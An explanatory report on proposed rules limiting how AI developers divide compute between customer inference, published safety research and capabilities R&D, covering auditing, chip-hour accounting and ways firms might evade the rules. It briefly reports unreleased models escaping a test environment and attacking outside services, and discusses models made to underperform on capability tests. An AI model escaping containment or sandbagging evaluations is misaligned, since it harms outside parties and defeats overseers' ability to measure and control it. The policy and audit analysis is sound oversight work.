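# Enforcing limits on how AI developers spend their compute: whistleblowers, audits and the difficulty of hiding spending

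## Compute, and why its division between uses might be regulated

A compute-allocation rule requires an AI developer to devote at least, or at most, a set share of its computing power to a particular use. One version would require a company to use most of its computing power to serve customers, reserve a portion for safety research that it publishes, and limit how much it uses to develop more capable models. The purpose is to slow the development of new AI capabilities without shutting down the products people already use. Interest in the idea grew during 2026, when employees and heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly that their industry might have to slow down.

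Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI systems. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. These chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. They measure the size of a single training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

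### What developers use it for

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. It follows a long period of research in which staff run smaller experiments, generate artificial training data, test which ideas hold up, and train models that the company never releases. Staff also run the company's own models internally, increasingly to write code and run experiments for the next model. All of this is capabilities R&D when the aim is a more capable model. Safety researchers need the same chips to test models for dangerous behaviour and work out how to control them. Companies also use compute for external inference, which means running finished models for customers and other people outside the company.

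Companies seldom publish how they divide compute between these uses. Using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on compute for inference in 2024. For part of the R&D figure, Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion that OpenAI had listed for research compute, because the cost was spread over "multiple years" and Epoch AI assumed this meant two. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

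In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, worked out how many hours of chip time that would take at realistic efficiency, and multiplied by a rental price. Final runs came to 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending, or about $500 million. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong, the method gave 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars. They also measure spending rather than operations performed, and the two differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. Still, at all three companies, most R&D compute spending went to something other than the final training runs of released models.

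Newer figures exist for OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) derived a split for Anthropic from the accounting lines in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public.

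| Developer and period | All compute | Training, research and internal use | Serving customers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $6.8bn | about $5bn (74%) | $1.8bn (26%) | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | roughly $17bn | about half | about half | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33bn | at least $1.20bn | $1.02bn (at most 44%) | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95bn | at least $5.93bn (66%) | $2.38bn (at most 27%) | Tom's Hardware |

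Inference rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute to about half in a single year, while the share Anthropic used for paying customers fell. So there is no natural split that a regulator could apply to every company. The companies' accounting categories also differ from those a rule would use. Nobody outside can tell how much of the R&D spending goes to safety research, and Anthropic's serving share depends on whether free users count as customers. Tom's Hardware put the cost of free access at up to $640 million, and including it would raise the share from 27% to as much as 34%.

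AI developers' spending on compute is growing fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an amended version of its S-1 reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The same amendment listed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

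Epoch AI's median estimates of developers' compute in December 2025 are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under a million for Meta's frontier laboratory and about 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million), but they give the order of magnitude.

### Three things a government could limit

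One option is a threshold on the size of a single training run, measured in FLOP. For any run above it, the developer would have to report the run, test the model or ask permission. This is comparatively simple, because such runs are few and distinct. But on OpenAI's 2024 figures, final runs account for only about a tenth of R&D spending. A developer could still run as many experiments as it liked, provided each stayed under the threshold.

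A cap on total chips would restrict far too much. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, so a general cap would mostly restrict other users. A cap on frontier developers alone would be better aimed, but it would limit compute for their products as well as their research, and a company could protect its research by turning customers away.

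An allocation rule restricts how a company uses its chips without limiting how many it has. Suppose an invented developer, the example company, has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and divides them roughly as Anthropic did in early 2026, with about 660,000 on research of all kinds and 270,000 on paying customers. A government then imposes a 70/25/5 rule: 70% for external inference, 25% for safety research with published code and results, and 5% for capabilities R&D. Customers get 700,000 chips, about two and a half times as many as before. Capabilities R&D gets 50,000, a cut of up to thirteenfold. The cut is smaller to the extent that some of the 660,000 chips were already used for safety research.

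The company would probably still have a good business in the short run. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 against $2.4 billion in serving costs, and it told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has. Tom's Hardware identified R&D as the main source of its operating loss. Prices would presumably fall if supply more than doubled, and they are already slipping. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. The larger risk comes later, if a competitor outside the rule releases a better model. A rule that binds every serious rival, rather than one company, removes most of that risk.

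It is harder to say how much a cut in R&D compute would slow progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that experiments need a great deal of compute and that many of the most notable inventions came from the companies that had the most. But Chinese developers, with roughly a tenth of the compute, have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier. They have done this partly through ingenuity and partly through copying, including distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If every frontier developer slowed down together, none of them would have a stronger model to copy from, so the Chinese record probably understates the effect of a cut. Still, a thirteenfold cut in compute would not necessarily make progress thirteen times slower, and no published figure settles how much slower it would be.

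### How the idea came forward in 2026

The people behind these proposals worry that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, and that progress will then be too fast for people to supervise. In early July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group has since proposed figures for how developers should divide their compute. Later in July, news emerged that unreleased OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

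More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared what is coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

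None of this explained what pacing would consist of. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, complained that the term was vague and defined it as specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, setting thresholds for them, and giving developers that cross a threshold incentives to move resources out of that research. Those resources would go either to spreading existing AI capabilities (inference and new applications) or to research that makes further automation safer. Pacing in this sense reallocates compute and talent, but it is milder than a compute-allocation rule because the Institute for Progress proposed incentives rather than obligations, specified no shares of compute, and made everything conditional on dangers that may not arrive.

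Sources disagree about whether AI progress is speeding up. The Institute for Progress noted that Anthropic's measurements show capabilities on a steeper trend since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety policy.

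In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators but made the rest depend on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the same position in the share prospectus, along with a claim that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not automate its own research. The main reason to consider a binding rule rather than a pledge is that a company that believes this will not cut its research alone, however sincere its executives are about the danger.

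### The case against pacing, and the replies

Slower progress would delay some of AI's benefits. The Institute for Progress itself lists faster economic growth and new cures among the things at stake. It replies that the freed compute would spread the benefits of existing AI more widely, and that frontier AI could still advance much faster than it does today, even at a deliberately slower pace. This answers only part of the objection, because a cure that depends on a model nobody has built yet would still come later.

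The strongest objection is competition with China. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts the gap in compute at about tenfold and argues that it is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, given export controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips. Even with that lead, a strict rule could leave US developers behind in research. A US developer with ten times the compute of a Chinese rival, but only 5% of it devoted to capabilities R&D, would have less compute for that work than a rival devoting two-thirds of its own. A mild rule might be workable in the US alone, but a 5% ceiling would need China to accept something similar. The letter's signatories did ask for an international effort.

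Other critics distrust the people who would hold the power, or the people asking for the rule. A government that can set a company's research budget can abuse that control, so the Institute for Progress opposes any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. It adds that an unprepared government facing a frightened public may adopt something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That argument supports preparing more strongly than it supports any particular rule. As for motives, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before it called for a slowdown in June. The timing may be a reason to doubt the company's word, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

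All of these replies depend on somebody being able to tell whether a company is obeying, which is far from obvious. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) it assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. A chip used to serve customers in the afternoon can therefore run an experiment at night. A company under a 5% ceiling would have a strong motive to let that happen, especially if it suspected its rivals of doing the same. Others claim that it is hard to secretly divert part of a budget this large, because so much money has to move and so many employees would see how the chips were used. Could a compute-allocation rule be enforced, and how large a breach could a determined company get away with?

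## What the proposed rules would oblige a company to show

The 70/25/5 split comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The group wrote it in about a week, called its ideas tentative and has since revised some of them. It suggested that the US government start with the simplest measure, a temporary pause during which companies would have to use 100% of their compute for external inference. After the pause, companies would have to use a minimum of about 70% for external inference and about 25% for transparent safety compute, meaning compute for safety research whose code and results they must publish, with limited exceptions. They could use the remaining 5% for capabilities R&D.

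For the example company and its million chips, the rule works out as follows.

| Use | Share | Chips | What the company has to show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External inference | at least 70% | 700,000 | The chips ran finished models for outsiders, and nothing from that work went back into training |
| Transparent safety compute | at least 25% | 250,000 | The chips ran safety research, and the company published the results and all code without an approved exemption |
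| Capabilities R&D | at most 5% | 50,000 | Nothing further |

The company has to account for 95% of its chips, but it never has to reveal what the remaining 50,000 are doing, so it can keep its most valuable research secret. Any chip whose work it can't explain counts toward the 5% ceiling. It seems right to put the burden of proof on the company.

The calculation leaves out idle chips, though, and there are always some. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen 2026), the group's revised proposal, gives an example disclosure in which 7% of a company's compute is idle because of spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. At that rate, the example company would have 930,000 of its million chips working. The two floors together require 950,000, so it would break the rule even if it did no capabilities research. The shares therefore have to be shares of compute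 in use. Somebody then has to verify that the idle chips are idle, because 70,000 chips is more than the whole allowance for capabilities R&D.

Another 4% in the same example, or 40,000 chips, goes to safeguard classifiers, the models that check customers' requests for misuse. Dean and Larsen put the classifiers in a separate category, but under the August rule a regulator would have to decide whether they count toward the 70%. They probably should, since a company without customers wouldn't need them.

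A complete pause is much easier to check than the 70/25/5 rule. During a pause any training run is a breach, so an auditor who finds one doesn't need to know how large it was. The 70/25/5 rule allows training, so an auditor who finds a run must add up all the others before knowing whether the company broke the rule. Some progress would still continue during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data for later use, and that their human researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models. A pause would also stop any safety research that needs compute. The group would have liked to allow such research, but auditors would then have to tell it apart from capabilities research, which would make the pause harder to check.

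### Who counts as a customer

Serving a customer and producing training data are the same operation on a chip, in which a finished model reads some text and writes more. Whether the work is external inference depends on who asked for it and what happens to the answer. A rule that covered only who asked would be easy to evade. An outside firm could pay the example company to have its model attempt a million programming problems, grade the attempts, and sell the successful ones back as training data. All of that compute would have served a paying customer, but the company would still have done part of its research. It could get a similar result by training on the logs of ordinary customers' conversations.

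The AI Futures Project therefore added that companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from external inference. An account of how a company used its chips can't show whether it kept either promise, so someone would also have to trace where its training data came from.

Dean and Larsen handle customer data differently. Their disclosure has a separate entry for customer inference that feeds back into training, including conversations the company paraphrases first, and they count it as capabilities compute. In their example it comes to 2% of all compute, which at the example company would be 20,000 chips, or two fifths of its capabilities allowance. Counting this ordinary practice against the allowance gives a company less reason to hide it than a ban would. But the number of chips may be a poor measure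 of the data's value, because a company could select the few conversations that would improve its next model the most.

Two regulated developers could also become each other's customers. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company might use other companies' publicly available models for its own AI research. Under an inference floor, this would benefit both companies, because the seller could count the work toward its own 70%. The ban on buying AI-generated data would cover training examples, but it's less clear that it would cover research code written by a rival's model. Regulators would probably have to exclude inference sold to other frontier developers for research from the seller's total.

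Privacy limits what an auditor can check. For each piece of external inference, the logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record the customer's account credential, the model, the time and the amount of text. They would also include the transcript, unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no record of the conversation. For customers with such contracts, an auditor could see who bought the inference and how much, but could not read the transcript to learn what it was for.

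The AI Futures Project thinks that whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify how a company allocates its compute, if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee, who could check that the inference was external and that nothing from it was used in training.

### Publication instead of purpose

The safety floor raises a harder problem of definition, because the same research often makes a model both safer and more capable. Researchers who find a way to catch errors in a model's reasoning can use it to supervise that model, or to train another that makes fewer errors. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of this kind, and it doubts that a regulator could separate the two when the company knows so much more about the work. Its answer is to check something simpler: whether the company published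 what it did. (A company could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.)

Publication is supposed to give companies an incentive not to use their safety chips for other research. If the example company used those chips to look for a better training method, it would pay for all of the compute and then have to give the method to its competitors. It would do better to do that work within its 5%, where it can keep the results private. Publication would also expose a flagrant abuse, such as a large training run labeled as safety research, to anyone who read the code.

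The part of this argument about what the company would give up is weak. The company has to spend a quarter of its compute on published research whatever happens, so a capabilities experiment displaces only the safety research it would otherwise have done on those chips. The deterrent should be the loss of its advantage over rivals, but the company keeps some of that advantage because its staff learn the result first and pick up practical knowledge that never reaches a paper. Publication also does more to discourage a race between companies than to slow the field as a whole, since every developer in the world can use a published method. The AI Futures Project recognises this and doesn't recommend that the US publish all of its AI research on its own, although it favours that under an international agreement.

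The group also allows for some leakage from safety research into capabilities in its projections. It assumes that the 25% of compute devoted to safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% devoted to capabilities R&D. The example company's 250,000 safety chips would then advance capabilities as much as 50,000 chips used for capabilities R&D, raising its effective allowance for that work to 100,000 chips. Nobody has measured the leakage, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

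Requiring more publication makes the floor easier to enforce, but it also makes safety research less useful. A company that must publish everything won't let its safety researchers use its production code or its best algorithms, because publication would reveal them. The researchers would then study systems that differ from the ones the company sells, and their findings might not carry over.

The AI Futures Project would begin with a floor of about 5% of compute for safety research, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish the results of every workload run on that compute, along with all the code except for categories approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the complete records and have instructions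 to make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. Once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research and little else, the government would raise the floor to 25%.

With the low starting point, the floors would be 70% and 5%, and the example company could use 250,000 chips for capabilities R&D, five times as many as under the full rule. To hold capabilities R&D at 5% during the trial, the government would have to set the inference floor at 90%.

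Publication doesn't remove the need for judgement either. An auditor who decides on redactions has to distinguish progress in capabilities from other findings to insist on its release. Publication was meant to avoid that distinction, though the auditor only has to make it for material that a company wants to withhold. A published paper also doesn't show how many chips the research used. A company could run a small experiment, report it honestly, and attribute ten times the compute to it, so auditors would have to match each publication to the workloads behind it.

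### Letting auditors judge the research

The AI Futures Project describes another design that it considers competitive with its own. Safety research would stay inside the company, and outside auditors would verify that it was safety research. They would also estimate how much the company could gain by building any capabilities insights into its frontier models, and the government would adjust the floor based on their estimate. Researchers could then work with production code without fear of leaks. But the auditors would have to estimate the value of ideas that nobody had yet tried at scale, relying mostly on information from the company, which would benefit from a low estimate.

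By November the group had moved toward this sort of classification. Dean and Larsen would cap capabilities compute directly, and they count as capabilities any work that has "any positive capabilities effects", even if it also improves safety. AI systems and people would together sort workloads by their effects instead of the researchers' intentions, and doubtful cases would count as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition, but they argue that the exact line matters little so long as a company can't use the exempt compute to greatly advance capabilities.

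*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out conditions for a usable definition. Restricting the activities it covers must substantially slow AI progress, even after companies have rearranged and renamed their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts must also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Westover and Sheffield point out that a very simple definition, which treats everything an AI company does as capabilities work, meets all of these conditions. They make exceptions only because safety research is valuable and because outside access to models spreads power and information. If the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development proved too hard to police, they would drop one or both. They also ignore activities that use little compute, which spares auditors many arguments.

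A strict definition avoids the need to publish everything, but it also puts some good safety research at a disadvantage. A project that makes models much safer and slightly more capable would compete for chips with the company's main research, and would usually lose. A strict definition still seems right for a ceiling as low as 5%, because if even a small share of the exempt compute went to restricted research, it could easily exceed the whole allowance.

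Dean and Larsen would keep some public disclosure as a check on how companies classify their projects. Every two weeks, for example, each company would disclose how it divided its compute and describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If misclassified projects had used a tenth of the compute in this category, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they had used 2%, a single sample would include one only 45% of the time, but six independent samples over three months would do so 97% of the time. Outsiders would still catch the company only if it described the project candidly enough for them to recognise the problem.

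### The trouble with a constant share

The AI Futures Project has doubts about fixing the shares permanently. Most of the extra time would come while AI systems were still relatively weak, but the group most wants it later, when the systems are more dangerous and could also help more with safety research.

A rule that slows progress by a fixed factor causes a longer delay when it applies earlier. Suppose a rule makes progress three times slower at every stage. A stage that would have taken twelve months takes thirty-six, a delay of two years. Later, when AI systems do most of the research, a comparable advance might take one month at full speed. The same rule stretches it to three months, a delay of only two months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the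 intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking over, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

The obvious remedy is to tighten the required shares as models improve. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the floors as they rise, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models reach 205 points, and more after that. It puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% figure comes from the share of capital costs that nuclear plants spend on safety, which is weak support for a rule about AI research.

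Any such adjustment also requires the company to show how capable its best internal model is, and the company has a reason to make that model perform badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using AI systems to search the company's research for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

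Early delay also has some value. If rivals can easily steal or copy an American model, keeping models weaker for longer gives them less to take while companies improve their security.

### Whether other rules would be easier to check

One alternative would restrict which models may help with AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It projects that this would allow faster progress than the compute floors while AI systems are weak and slower progress once they are strong, which is closer to what the group wants. The public would also usually have access to a model before the company used it to develop its successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's 30 November outline for legislation included a milder version, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before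 powerful new models could help develop more advanced ones.

A date is easier to verify than a percentage if everyone agrees on when training ended. Companies often continue to adjust a model after its main training run, so they could dispute the end date. Auditors would also have to look at what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project believes this is feasible with practice. It would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The difficulty of separating safety research from capabilities research therefore arises under this rule too.

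Limits on capability would need fewer judgements about daily work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none would cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. An auditor with access to a model can measure its perplexity in an afternoon, but can't measure a model that the company has hidden. Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be.

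The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term system is a limit on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below, say, 1% a month. The group derives this figure from an example in which three companies take 18 months at full speed to get from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms the top human experts, and regulation reduces the total risk to about 40%. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and a 1% risk in each compounds to about 42%. But the regulation is meant to lengthen this period, and if the period lasted 30 months, the same monthly limit would permit a total risk of about 60%.

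The larger difficulty is that nobody can check such an estimate against a fact. If an assessor reports 0.8% when the honest answer is 3%, nobody can prove the error, as they could if an auditor miscounted chips. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press assessors for low numbers, and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. It regards compute shares as safer from both kinds of abuse because they are more "black-and-white". The grey areas in its own categories weaken this argument, but compute shares are still the safer measure.

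A much simpler proposal would set no limit and would instead require each developer to publish its total spending on compute every day, confirmed by an auditor and broken down into training and inference. Rivals would watch one another's figures and raise the alarm at a sudden increase. Supporters argue that spending is more objective than risk and that severe penalties for executives would prevent outright fraud. The total would be fairly easy to confirm from bills and contracts, but the breakdown would not be, because a chip that a company owns or leases for a year costs the same whatever it is used for. The training figure would depend on how the company classified its chips' work, as it does under an allocation rule.

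Some companies have already begun to disclose voluntarily, though less often than the proposed rules would require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, and included a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic has also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would monitor such measurements.

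Lifland argues that almost every way of slowing AI development, short of switching the chips off, needs verified figures for compute allocation. He wrote for the AI Futures Project, which has a stake in the idea, but the reasoning is hard to fault. A company can evade a waiting period, a safety requirement or a ban on large training runs by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody is monitoring. That compute can be mislabelled, meaning that declared chips are doing different work from what the company reports, or undeclared, meaning that the company never reported the chips. To rule out both, an auditor needs a complete list of the company's chips and a record of what each one did.

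## Counting compute and balancing the account

An auditor with a full list of a company's chips and a record of their work can balance compute much as an accountant balances money. Used and idle capacity should add up to the company's total capacity, and the company has to explain any difference. Compute is easier to account for this way than most other inputs to AI research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, points out that datasets and algorithms take up little physical space, while electricity and water have many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialised, and large AI projects need thousands of them.

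### Dollars, FLOP or chip-hours

Spending is easy to check, because suppliers send invoices and financial auditors already read them. But companies pay very different prices for the same chip, depending on when they signed the contract and for how long. If the rule limited dollars, a company would do its capabilities research on its cheapest chips. Say the example company pays $3 an hour for chips it rents at short notice and $1.50 for chips it owns (both prices are invented). If it served customers only on the rented chips and did all its research on the chips it owns, a 70/25/5 split of spending would put almost 8% of its chips on capabilities R&D.

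Counting FLOP gets closer to the work itself. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use this formula to work out how much compute a cloud provider has supplied to each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches, is the hard part of counting compute. Baker and colleagues estimate that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, hardware and software. Where a provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest applying a default value to the hours the provider billed, or working back from power consumption.

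A rule in FLOP would also have to specify whether repeated operations count. During training, a chip often recalculates an intermediate result because storing it would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures can be correct. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which leaves out the repeats, from hardware FLOP, which includes them. If the rule used hardware FLOP, a company could raise its safety share by needlessly repeating operations in its safety experiments.

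Neither problem affects shares measured in chip-hours, because an hour on a chip counts the same however hard the chip works and whatever work it repeats. Chip-hours are also the industry's standard billing unit. The table gives the example company's shares in all three units. It uses the same invented prices and assumes utilisation of 10% for external inference, 20% for safety research and 40% for capabilities R&D.

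| Use | Share of chip-hours | Share of dollars | Share of FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External inference | 70% | 82% | 50% |
| Transparent safety compute | 25% | 15% | 36% |
| Capabilities R&D | 5% | 3% | 14% |

With the same chips doing the same work, the company obeys the rule when compute is measured in chip-hours, falls well short on safety research when it is measured in dollars, and exceeds the capabilities ceiling almost threefold when it is measured in FLOP. A company that could choose its own unit would have little need to cheat, because it could pick one that showed it complying.

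Chip-hours have drawbacks too. If a company doubled the utilisation of its 50,000 capabilities chips, it would get twice as much computation from them, but its share measured in chip-hours would still be 5%. The conversion into H100-equivalents is also open to dispute. A new chip might run 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in one number format and five times as fast in another, and its memory may matter more than either figure when it runs models for customers. A regulator would have to publish a conversion table and keep it current. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, suggest revising such standards every three or six months.

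Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and for compute, because a developer can often trade one for the other. For example, it can replace human-written data, which is expensive but needs no compute, with machine-generated data, which is cheap but needs a lot. For an allocation rule, it seems best to set the limits in chip-hours and use the dollar figures to check the total. If the example company's invoices add up to enough to pay for 1.1 million chips but its list shows only a million, the auditors can ask about the difference.

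### Which chips belong in the total

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for laws that take effect once a single model's development passes some threshold, but most of the principles also apply to a whole company. The most important is to count everything the developer spends, including failed experiments, abandoned versions and the generation of training data. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, had recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out recomputed operations and discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that developers would then move work into whatever the rules left out. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train it.

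A company-wide account makes this trick much harder. If the company leaves the stronger model's training out of one category, those chip-hours must appear in another category or leave a gap in the account.

Owned and rented chips should both count toward the account of whoever decides what they run. If the example company owns 600,000 chips and rents 400,000, all one million belong in its account, and the cloud providers leave the 400,000 out of theirs. Rented chips are in one respect easier to audit than owned ones, because a second company has its own record of the hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs, compare the sum with the hours billed, and report twice a year. They warn that a customer could spread its work over several providers to stay below a limit, so the providers would probably have to share records, as banks do to detect fraud.

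Partners' chips are harder to account for. Suppose a cloud company offers the example company's models to its own customers and runs them on 300,000 of its own chips. If the example company could add these to its external inference and its total, it would have 1.3 million chips, and its 5% allowance would rise from 50,000 chips to 65,000 even though it hadn't bought or rented any more. Leaving partners out entirely would be worse, because a partner could then do the company's research for it. The sensible rule is to count research that anyone does for the company toward its ceiling, but not to count inference that a partner runs on the partner's own chips toward the company's floor. Casper and colleagues' definition of a developer would help, since it treats several legal entities in a formal partnership as one.

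A company that pays to use another developer's model for its research won't know how much compute its queries used. Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the amount from the market price of compute, much as accountants estimate the fair value of an asset, provided that it justifies the estimate in an itemised report that an auditor can examine. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, $100 million of such purchases comes to 25 million chip-hours, or about 6% of the example company's yearly capabilities allowance.

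A company should enter every chip in the account on the day it arrives and remove it only when somebody confirms that it has gone. Until then, a failed chip should count as idle. Idle hours don't count toward the required shares, but the company still has to report them, because otherwise it could hide secret research by listing the chips as broken. Chips that wait overnight for customers should probably also count as idle. If they counted as external inference, a company could meet much of its floor with chips that served nobody.

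Auditors can't assume that idle machines are what they appear to be. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. They advise inspectors to test whether equipment works. An auditor would have to test idle chips too, and also examine the ones that the company says are broken.

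The length of the accounting period matters too. If the shares only had to hold on average over a year, a company could devote 60% of its chips to capabilities R&D for one month and none for the other eleven. The fortnightly disclosures that Dean and Larsen suggest would mostly prevent this.

### Balancing the account

Once everyone agrees on the unit and the list of chips, the calculation is a subtraction:

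unexplained remainder = available chip-hours − declared uses − idle time

A million H100-equivalents have 8.76 billion available chip-hours in a year of 8,760 hours. Suppose 7% of those chip-hours are idle and the example company declares the following.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
| --- | --- |
| Available | 8,760 |
| External inference | −5,396 |
| Transparent safety compute | −1,927 |
| Capabilities R&D | −386 |
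| Idle and failed | −613 |
| Unexplained remainder | 438 |

The company appears to obey the rule because its declared uses divide almost exactly 70/25/5, but 438 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. That is 5% of capacity, or 50,000 chips running all year. If those chip-hours went to capabilities R&D, its true share was about 10% of the compute in use, rather than the declared 5%.

Each entry has to be measured separately. If the company measures only its research and records everything else as external inference, the remainder will always be zero, whether or not the entries are accurate.

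Real measurements never agree perfectly. Two jobs share a chip, logs miss the minutes when a job crashes, and staff disagree about when a new rack started work. Assume that these errors together give the remainder a standard error of 2% of capacity, or about 175 million chip-hours. The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce in an honest account. A gap of 5% would then be 2.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, but an honest company would often show a gap of 1%, which is half a standard error.

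Auditors won't necessarily catch even the missing 5%. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and auditors investigate every gap larger than two standard errors, they will wrongly suspect an honest company about 2% of the time. They will catch a company diverting 5% of its capacity about 69% of the time, but one diverting 1% only about 7% of the time. If they wait for a gap of three standard errors, they will almost never suspect an honest company, but they will miss the 5% diversion more often than they catch it.

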